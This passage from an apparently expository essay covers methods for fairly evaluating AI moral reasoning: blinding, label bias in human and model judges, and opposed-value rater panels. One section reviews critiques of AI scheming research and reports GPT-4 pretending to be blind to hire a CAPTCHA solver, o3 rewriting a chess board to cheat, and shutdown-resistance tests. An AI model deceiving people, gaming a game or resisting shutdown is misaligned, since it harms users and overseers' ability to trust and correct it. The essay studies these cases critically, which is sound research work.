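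A model may also behave consistently because it saw the test in training. In one of the scenarios used by Libert and colleagues, an AI system managing investments could trade on inside information. Changing the wording and sentence structure strongly affected how often four of the models did so. Three others, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never did so in 27,000 reworded trials. These three may reliably avoid insider trading, but the scenario came from a published study, so they may instead have learned to recognise it.

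Researchers can make consistency more informative by adding the opposite test, in which a small change in wording makes a large moral difference. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes such a test, based on 464 moral scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings had a 0.95 correlation with people's. For the new test, researchers changed a few words in some of the scenarios to alter their meaning, and predicted that people's ratings would shift more than the models' ratings.

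In the case of the man with terminal cancer, a test could change "he has asked to be told everything" to "he has asked to be told nothing". Evaluators who disagree about the original case could still agree that this change strengthens the argument for withholding the news. A model that ignored the change would fail the test, even if its judgment stayed the same when only an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, changed.

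Passing both tests would show that a model responds to the right things in the right direction, but not that it gives them the right weight. A model that always treated family loyalty as only slightly relevant could still give stable judgments under trivial changes and shift correctly when the patient's wishes changed. A consistency test can't determine whether the model undervalues loyalty, because that is a moral question.

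## What evaluators expect to find, and how blinding limits it

An evaluator with no view on whether a doctor should tell a man that he has terminal cancer can still grade a chatbot's answer with bias, because of what they expect from a chatbot or hope the study will show. Researchers can try to correct for these expectancy effects after collecting the ratings, or try to prevent them by blinding, which means withholding the information that would create the expectation.

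### A horse, sixty rats and a chimpanzee

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know themselves, and Hans usually failed. He had been responding to questioners' tiny movements. They leaned forward slightly when he began to tap and raised their heads when he reached the right number. They didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst found it hard to stop doing it himself even after he discovered the cue. Keeping the answer from questioners therefore prevents such cues more reliably than asking them to be fair.

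In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve psychology students five ordinary rats each, assigned at random, to train in a simple maze. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to do well in mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to do badly. The rats that were supposed to do well made about 50% more correct choices. Students who expected good results also reported handling their rats more gently, so those rats may really have learned better.

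*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* defines the "Rosenthal effect" more narrowly, as investigators interpreting a result to fit the response they were looking for, even if that response is absent. A researcher's expectations can therefore change the behaviour they measure, or only how they interpret it.

Both seem to have happened when psychologists tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Enthusiasts took this as a new name for the swan, but Washoe might have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were there. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. When he studied his videos of Nim's sessions,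 he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, was a jumbled, repetitive request for an orange.

Researchers can make the same mistakes with a chatbot. Suppose a model's answer about the terminal diagnosis leaves out the patient's wishes, and the researcher asks, "And what would he want?" The model will then discuss his wishes, and the researcher may credit it with having noticed them. Asking every model the same fixed questions prevents this prompting, but a hopeful researcher may still read a deep point into a vague sentence.

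### Ape language and AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that research on *scheming* risks repeating the errors of the ape-language studies. An AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Many researchers looking for scheming belong to a close-knit community worried about dangerous AI, so they may be prone to over-interpret behaviour that resembles it. Summerfield and colleagues criticise studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, not specifying what would count as evidence, and describing models too freely as having beliefs and intentions.

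In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which is close to what Nim's trainers did. In another study, researchers testing whether models cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues still accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

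They also propose a control condition. Some researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, then report any failure to shut down as resistance. The control would tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavered just as much over the desserts, its wavering over the shutdown would be poor evidence that it wanted to keep running.

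These criticisms are weaker against a study that only tries to show that something can happen. A researcher testing the claim that a model always follows its rules needs just one clear violation, and a control group would add little. One example can also be good evidence of an ability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. Controls are essential for claims about how often a model would misbehave without encouragement, because researchers can easily write a prompt that produces almost any behaviour.

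The objection to mental language is more debatable. Deception is hard to define without it, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you think is false. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of what the actor is like. But people who use a chatbot deal with the character it plays, so that character's apparent goals matter to them whatever the underlying model is like.

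The paper argues by analogy and doesn't measure how much researchers' expectations have affected any particular result. In studies of moral reasoning, expectations could bias judgments in either direction. One researcher may see moral insight in a thoughtful answer about the terminal diagnosis, while another sees phrases recycled from training data in the same answer. It would help to test whether these researchers could tell the answer from a version with its best point removed when blind to which was which.

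### People's beliefs about the author

The first experiment on whether evaluators mark down moral judgments from AI looks convincing but has an important weakness. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from models in the GPT-3.5 family. The scenarios ranged from whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer to whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Another 230 people then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, earning a small bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, even after the researchers disguised a model's answers by shortening them and adding typos.

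However, the researchers did not tell participants who had written each answer. Participants formed their own beliefs while reading, so those who found an answer repellent may have concluded that a machine had written it. Something else could also have caused both the suspicion and the disagreement. The version published in August 2026, *A moral Turing test*, reports that cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" influenced both people's guesses and their agreement. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected AI to favour it. The experiment therefore shows that suspicion of AI and disagreement were correlated, but not that suspicion causes disagreement.

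Assigning labels at random solves this problem. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) did so in *Label Over Logic?*, using comments on news stories about fairly neutral topics. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The researchers told each of 505 Americans that the comments came from one kind of source, or told them nothing about the source, and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. The average ratings of the fallacious comments were:

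| Label | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Crediting a human as the main author raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point compared with no label, while the AI label didn't lower them. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and got similar ratings under every label. As a result, people who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, but people who thought a human was mainly responsible rated them only about half a point higher. This second group also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully. If moral advice worked the same way, naming the authors would raise human advisers' ratings most when their reasoning was bad.

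Labels don't always have this effect. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, attributing moral advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher made no difference to its ratings. Researchers therefore can't correct for bias against AI by adding a fixed amount to its scores.

Expectations about a chatbot's politics can matter too. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a short conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the other party. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

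Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Participants who had read that warning also wrote more and argued more, much as Edwards and Smith would predict of people searching for objections. They rated ChatGPT about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive. But their arguing probably changed ChatGPT's replies, so the two groups weren't judging the same text. The experiment also measured persuasion, not the quality of moral reasoning. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who has already read that a model is "woke" or right-wing may look harder for faults in its answers.

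### Telling a model judge who wrote the text

Author labels can also change the judgments of AI models. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics, including lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 assessments. In one condition, the statement had no named author. In the others, the researchers attributed it to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to an AI model.

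All four models agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China than with unattributed statements. Across all topics, agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 percentage points. On politics and international relations, it fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and less than 5 for the other two.

One example looks very much like an expectancy effect. DeepSeek gave the same statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. But Germani and Spitale measured agreement, so their results don't show how much the attribution would have changed the models' grades for reasoning quality.

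In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how authorship labels affect quality ratings. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Because the models wrote no stories, their writing styles could not influence the judges. The researchers presented the same selections either as the judge's own or as another model's, and matched them so that their true source made almost no difference. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". Most judges both raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second, compared with no label.

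The effect was smaller and less uniform when the models judged research proposals on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Germani and Spitale had found nearly the opposite of the story results, with three of their four models agreeing less with statements when told the statements were their own. The studies used different models and questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict which way a label will shift a new judge's scores.

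Some labels may have little effect on some judges. Nahar and colleagues gave the comments with human and AI labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no reliable difference between any two labels. These models might be less sensitive to authorship, or a label might influence the grade less when the judge is assessing a definite fallacy than when it is assessing a story or a political opinion. If the second explanation is right, labels should matter more when a judge has to decide how well an answer weighs honesty against family loyalty.

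### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

Medical researchers have tested the effects of blinding far more thoroughly than AI researchers have. In a clinical trial, an assessor may judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's movement has improved. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective, so judging them was somewhat like grading an argument.

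The researchers compared odds ratios from blinded and unblinded assessors. An odds ratio here is the odds of treatment failure among treated patients divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.75, unblinded assessors would typically find 0.48, making a modest benefit look large.

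The total numbers of failures that the assessors recorded show how this happened:

| | Blinded assessors | Unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control patients | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, but especially towards treated patients. That extra leniency created most of the treatment's apparent benefit.

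In a typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% would have removed the bias. Agreement between graders is therefore poor evidence that expectations haven't affected a comparison. When two AI models are close in quality, a few generous marks for the one researchers hope will win could decide the result.

Evaluators usually score moral answers on a scale instead of marking them pass or fail. *The impact of blinding on trial results* cites one study that compared blinded and unblinded assessors who used subjective scales in the same trials. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is less than half the average agreement effect in the political experiments, but the same ratio may not hold for moral answers.

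A larger study found no average effect of blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) examined 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. In the 46 with subjective outcomes judged by observers, odds ratios from unblinded trials were on average 1.01 times those from blinded trials, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.18. Bias was not clearly greater when outcomes were more subjective.

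The main difference is that Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. Trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in ways that could hide an effect. But the known differences don't easily explain the null result. Trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to have concealed in advance which treatment the next patient would get. Failing to conceal this tends to exaggerate benefits, so it should have made the unblinded trials look more biased.

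The two results also conflict less than their averages suggest, because an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14% would fit within both intervals. Researchers may have used both kinds of assessor in trials where they had particular reason to worry about bias. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving no average effect. Among the 21 trials, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, although part of that range must be due to chance. Likewise, a panel of AI enthusiasts and AI sceptics might show no average expectancy effect even if nearly every member was biased.

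Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) later combined 41 studies of trial methods in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits when outcomes are subjective, with an average ratio of 0.69. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommended that trials keep using blinding until others had repeated their study. The same advice makes sense for moral evaluation, where removing a name from an answer takes very little effort.

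### Hiding the source and the model's name

To hide whether a person or an AI wrote an answer, researchers put all the answers in one format, remove signatures and phrases such as "as an AI", and show them in random order. The person who keeps the record of who wrote each answer should not grade anything. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a similar division of labour in a trial where a surgeon inserted a catheter and a technician then either delivered the real treatment or didn't, so the surgeon needn't know which patients got it.

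To hide which model wrote an answer, researchers should give each answer its own code, because raters who see dozens of answers from "Model A" can learn its habits and form an expectation about it. If the judge is a model, researchers also have to remove model names from file names, instructions and any earlier conversation in the prompt.

An answer's style is the most obvious clue to whether a person or an AI wrote it. Participants in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues usually identified the AI's text once they were asked to look for it, and those in *A moral Turing test* did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Researchers can have a third model rewrite all the answers in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. But the rewriting model might strengthen a weak argument or drop a qualification, so someone has to check that the reasoning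 is unchanged.

Removing style may still not be enough to hide which model gave an answer. In the story experiment, the models only chose items from a fixed list, yet a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A model that nearly always suggests consulting a hospital ethics committee would still be recognisable however someone reworded its answer.

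Researchers can measure leaks by asking raters to guess the source. A common measure in medicine is the *Bang index*, calculated separately for each group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses.

The index is 0 if people guess at chance and 1 if everyone guesses correctly, while "don't know" counts as neither correct nor wrong. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?* reports values of 0.09 and −0.10 for assessors' guesses about two groups of patients, which suggests that the blinding worked. If every rater guesses and 70% are right, the index is 0.4, so raters can still identify the source much better than chance. But a correct guess doesn't always mean that the format or style revealed the author. Raters who think AI gives better advice might guess correctly because they noticed that an answer was better.

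Names within the text can bias a judge too. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested this for *Poli-Bias*, which examines whether models treat countries equally. They gave seven models pairs of imaginary conflicts that differed only in which country was the aggressor. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each pair of responses from 0 to 15 for how unequally they treated the two countries. The researchers later hid the country names in some of the pairs and had Claude score them again.

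Masking the names barely changed the scores. Agreement between the masked and original scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 when Claude rescored pairs with the names visible. Masking lowered the scores for countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries. The names therefore seem to have had little influence on this judge. But a masked response could still reveal a country by mentioning a particular treaty or dispute, and the test would then underestimate the judge's bias. Comparing two responses for equal treatment also gives the judge less reason to take a side than grading a single argument does.

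Hiding an answer's source doesn't stop evaluators from judging it by whether they agree with it. A rater who thinks the doctor should tell the patient can still mark down an anonymous answer that recommends respecting the family. Model judges can do the same. When Germani and Spitale hid who had written the statements about Taiwan, DeepSeek's average agreement was 92% with its own statements but only 56% with Grok 2's.

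### Hiding the hypothesis

Even if raters don't know who wrote an answer, they may try to give the researchers the result they seem to want. To prevent this, researchers can hire raters who have no stake in the outcome and tell them only that they will be grading moral advice, not that the study compares two models or that one has had special training in ethics. The researchers can also replace the models' names with codes until they have finished analysing the scores, so that they can't tell which scores support their hypothesis.

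Hróbjartsson and colleagues used a version of this in their own review. They wanted to rate how subjective each trial's outcome was without being influenced by how biased its assessors had turned out to be, so they had colleagues blank out the relevant results in the trial reports first. Someone grading moral answers could likewise have earlier scores, a model's reputation on other tests and the other raters' comments hidden before starting.

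The instructions or the choice of questions often reveal the hypothesis to evaluators. Garcia and colleagues told participants that they would judge answers from both people and AI, and paid them for spotting the difference. This was necessary for testing detection, but it also encouraged participants to think about the source while deciding whether they agreed. A form with ten questions about empathy would suggest that the researchers expect a difference in empathy. A prompt telling a model judge to "check whether the improved model reasons better" states the hypothesis outright.

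Raters can also work out the hypothesis from the answers. If every pair contains one polished answer and one plain one, they may guess that the study is comparing AI with people. Researchers can vary the pairs, sometimes including two answers from the same source, and ask raters at the end what they thought the study was about. Excluding raters who guessed correctly is risky, however, because they may be the ones who read most carefully.

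Researchers who grade the answers themselves know what they hope to find. Hiding the source and the model's name makes it harder for them to tell which grades would support that result.

### Hiding the verdict

Hiding the verdict is the only form of blinding aimed directly at the agreement effect, and it is the hardest to do. Suppose an answer about the terminal diagnosis reads:

"The man has a right to information about his own condition. His family fears that the news would crush him, but nobody has asked him how much he wants to know. The doctor should tell him."

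An editor could delete the last sentence, but most raters would still guess the verdict. The word "but" sets aside the family's fear in favour of asking the man. The editor could therefore remove that word too, and put the points in alphabetical order so that their sequence gives nothing away:

- His family fears that the news would crush him.
- Nobody has asked him how much he wants to know.
- The man has a right to information about his own condition.

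Two of the three points still favour telling him. An answer against telling him might mention that he has always left medical decisions to his eldest son. Good reasoning for a verdict is mostly reasons for that verdict, so the editor can't remove every clue to the verdict without removing the reasoning.

Each deletion also limits what a rater can grade:

| What the editor removes | What still suggests the verdict | What the rater can no longer grade |
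|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | The weighing, order and choice of points | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Also the words that weigh one point against another | The order and choice of points | How well the answer weighs them |
| Also the original order | The choice of points | How the argument develops |

A partial leak can still be worth having. Let *g* be the share of raters who guess the verdict correctly, and suppose that raters respond to a guessed verdict just as they would to a stated one. If agreement normally adds *a* points, raters who share the answer's true verdict will gain an average of *ga* points from it. Raters who oppose that verdict will gain (1 − *g*)*a*, because some of them wrongly think the answer is on their side. The remaining agreement effect is the difference,

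*ga* − (1 − *g*)*a* = *a*(2*g* − 1).

If the agreement effect is 4 points and raters guess the verdict correctly 80% of the time, 2.4 points remain, and none remain if their guesses are no better than chance. The fraction that remains, 2*g* − 1, equals the Bang index when everyone makes a guess, so researchers can estimate it by having a separate group guess the verdicts from the edited answers. The estimate will be too high if raters react less strongly to a verdict they have only inferred.

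Keeping only the answers whose verdicts raters can't guess would favour answers that give equal space to both sides and exclude many that argue firmly for one. This would bias the evaluation towards balance before anyone graded an answer.

A more practical approach is to grade in two stages. Raters first see only the list of points, and grade whether the answer identified the relevant considerations and noticed what information is missing. They then lock in those marks, read the full answer, and grade its weighing and conclusion. This helps protect the marks for identifying considerations from the agreement effect, but not the marks for weighing.

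In the two-stage method, whoever makes the lists can introduce bias. An editor who thinks the doctor should tell the patient might reduce the eldest son's role to "family preferences" while copying every detail about the patient's rights. A model could make thousands of lists cheaply but might introduce the same bias. Researchers would therefore need to compare a sample of the lists with the original answers, checking especially whether the lists omit more details from one side than the other.

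## Using raters with opposed values

Blinding can rarely hide the verdict of a moral answer, so researchers may have to choose or instruct raters in ways that offset the raters' priors. *Adversarial rating* can mean recruiting raters whose priors conflict, assigning raters to attack an answer whatever they think of it, or designing the study with colleagues who expect the opposite result.

### Panels with conflicting priors

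For the terminal diagnosis case, a researcher would ask a large pool of people for their verdicts, then recruit equal numbers who would tell the man and who would respect his family's wish not to. Each rater would grade the same set of answers independently. If raters on both sides raise the marks of answers they agree with by the same amount, this bias cancels out in the ranking, but a value that both sides share still affects it.

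The researcher should publish each side's average as well as the overall one. An answer that gets 7 from both sides has the same overall average as an answer that gets 9 from one side and 5 from the other, but only the first answer seemed well argued to raters who disagreed with it.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used raters from both American parties to study political slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers head to head without knowing which models wrote them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

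The Democrats' judgments are more informative here. Republicans might call an answer slanted because they disagree with it, but Democrats had less reason to notice a slant towards their own side, since people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased. Both groups may still have expected AI to lean left, because hiding a model's name doesn't remove that expectation. Perceived slant also doesn't measure reasoning quality, because a well-argued answer can favour one side.

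The researchers also told models to be neutral, which reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. A study with only Republican raters would therefore have overestimated the effect of this instruction on the public as a whole.

### Raters assigned to find fault

An assigned critic lists the strongest objections to an answer, regardless of its verdict. To use critics fairly, a researcher would give every answer a critic with the same instructions and time, then pass the objections to another rater for grading. This counteracts the uneven search for flaws that Edwards and Smith described, because the critic looks for flaws even in arguments the rater likes. But the rater still decides how serious each objection is, and can dismiss those that count against a verdict they like.

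Most of the evidence comes from research on group decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people made better judgments when they heard a *devil's advocate*, someone told to argue against a position, than when they didn't. Sincere dissenters seem to help even more. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with other people, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view.

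The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues followed this up in 2001 by varying what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates, even one known to believe the assigned position. Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

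In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Real disagreement among members did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing investment when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

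These results may not transfer fully to grading. Because the arguments in the compensation experiment were identical, participants must have been reacting to the knowledge that the dissenter was playing a role. A rater who reads written objections doesn't have to know whether the critic believed them, so the disadvantage of role-played dissent could disappear. But because the arguments were fixed, the experiment couldn't test whether sincere critics find better objections. Someone who thinks the doctor should tell may struggle to see what is wrong with a "tell him" answer. It would be safer to recruit each answer's critic from people who reject its verdict.

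### Asking raters to consider the opposite

A cheaper option is to ask raters to criticise their own judgments. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, on how people assess new evidence about social issues and how they test impressions of someone's personality. They prompted people to consider the opposite either with explicit instructions or with materials that made it more obvious. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

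The difference makes sense if biased raters already think they are being fair, because an instruction to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. Telling them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task, such as asking whether they would have deducted as many marks for the same omission in an answer with the other verdict.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* offers two less flattering explanations. People who imagine an opposing possibility may average the two views, or they may feel less certain and choose a rating nearer the middle of the scale. Either would shrink the agreement effect, but a rater who moves every mark towards 5 out of 10 also makes good and bad reasoning harder to tell apart. Researchers using the instruction should therefore check that raters still score strong arguments clearly higher than deliberately weakened ones.

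### Debates judged by people who disagree

AI models can also act as the critics. In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with 34 people who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. For comparison, they also tested a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

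Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it at about 60%. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. When judges started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of their final answers were right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied 507 people judging claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again didn't help. Combining the judges' separate votes gave 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This is a reason to collect marks from a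 panel with opposed values separately, before any discussion.

All of these claims had right answers, so the researchers could tell whether a judge who changed sides had improved. Nobody can make that check for the terminal diagnosis. A rater who reads a debate about it will at least see objections to both verdicts, but might change their marks because they reasoned better or only because one debater was more persuasive. In the No-Consensus experiment, debate mostly failed to make model judges neutral again.

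### Checking that raters understand the other side

A panel of raters with opposed values is of little use if its members don't understand the arguments they mark down. The *ideological Turing test* checks whether they do. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 to test whether people can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. For example, a rater who would tell the man could write a case for respecting his family's wish, and people who hold that view would judge it without knowing who wrote it.

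*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports a large version of the test, run in the UK on veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers asked 600 people for three reasons supporting their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing the writers' positions. A reason written by an opponent passed if a supporter of the position agreed with it at least as much as supporters agreed, on average, with one another's reasons.

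About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. These rates are better than they may sound, because many real reasons must also fall below the average for real reasons. But the researchers had rewritten the reasons in the first person and removed insults. One person had described vaccine refusers as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, and the edited version kept only the belief. Some writers who passed may therefore have felt more contempt for the other side than their edited reasons suggested.

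People who passed the test were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, though the difference was often small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. People who said they often researched a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. Researchers therefore can't replace the test by asking raters how well they know the other side.

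Americans are also good at imitating the other party's supporters. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study of 1,648 people, Democrats and Republicans both wrote convincing statements explaining why they supported the party they opposed.

Taking the test can change a rater's views. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue either for their own view on a divisive issue or for the opposite one. Those who wrote in favour of the opposite view moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, and those who defended it in a debate moved by 0.51. Some of this movement remained weeks later. How well people argued, as judged by other participants, did not predict how much their views changed.

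This might make raters fairer, but it also weakens the opposition the researcher recruited them for, so raters should state their verdicts both before and after the test. Passing the test shows only that a rater can reproduce the other side's reasons. The rater might still give those reasons too little credit.

### Researchers who design the test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers with opposing views agree on a test and run it together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes one such project and recommends a procedure for such collaborations.

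The two sides appoint a trusted colleague as arbiter. They jointly design a first study, repeat any disputed unpublished experiment, and say in advance which results would change their minds. The arbiter records these predictions and controls the data. Because the first study will probably settle little, each side may then propose one more. They work to agreed deadlines and publish together, writing separate discussion sections if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other side.

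Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about why people make an error when judging Linda, an imaginary woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. People often estimate that more women like her are feminist bank tellers than are bank tellers, which is impossible. Kahneman thought people judged by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Hertwig thought some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as including everyone in either group. He expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

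Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description:

| Other categories shown | Bank tellers | "And" version | "And are" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None (Hertwig's design) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five (Kahneman's design) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed removing the extra category, and the error disappeared with the wording "and are". Kahneman proposed adding several categories, and the error came back. Neither had foreseen this pattern. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions prevented people from judging by resemblance. Either researcher working alone could have stopped after the experiment that supported his view.

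The method was older than they thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), the journal reported that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had worked in a similar way before. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT lists the outcome as mixed: people made the error about Linda, ambiguity did not explain it, and a similar story about a man called James produced no error.

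Later collaborations have had mixed success. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Mellers and found a plateau only among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the sample. They traced much of the conflict to the older survey, which distinguished degrees of unhappiness better than degrees of happiness. In 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness published tests they had designed together. Some results contradicted each theory, and the dispute continued.

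This method would suit Chiu and colleagues' dispute with Zhu and Lazar over MoReBench's rubrics. The two teams could agree on how to rewrite the criteria and which judge to use, then test the original and rewritten rubrics on the experts' arguments of known quality. Chiu and colleagues might agree to accept the rewritten rubrics if those separated good arguments from bad as well as the originals did, and Zhu and Lazar might agree to drop the rewritten rubrics otherwise.

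Designing a study jointly makes it harder for researchers to pick the cases, rubric or interpretation that favours their hypothesis. It does not correct for the raters' own priors, and two teams of academic philosophers may share assumptions that neither thinks to question.

### Model judges with opposed personas

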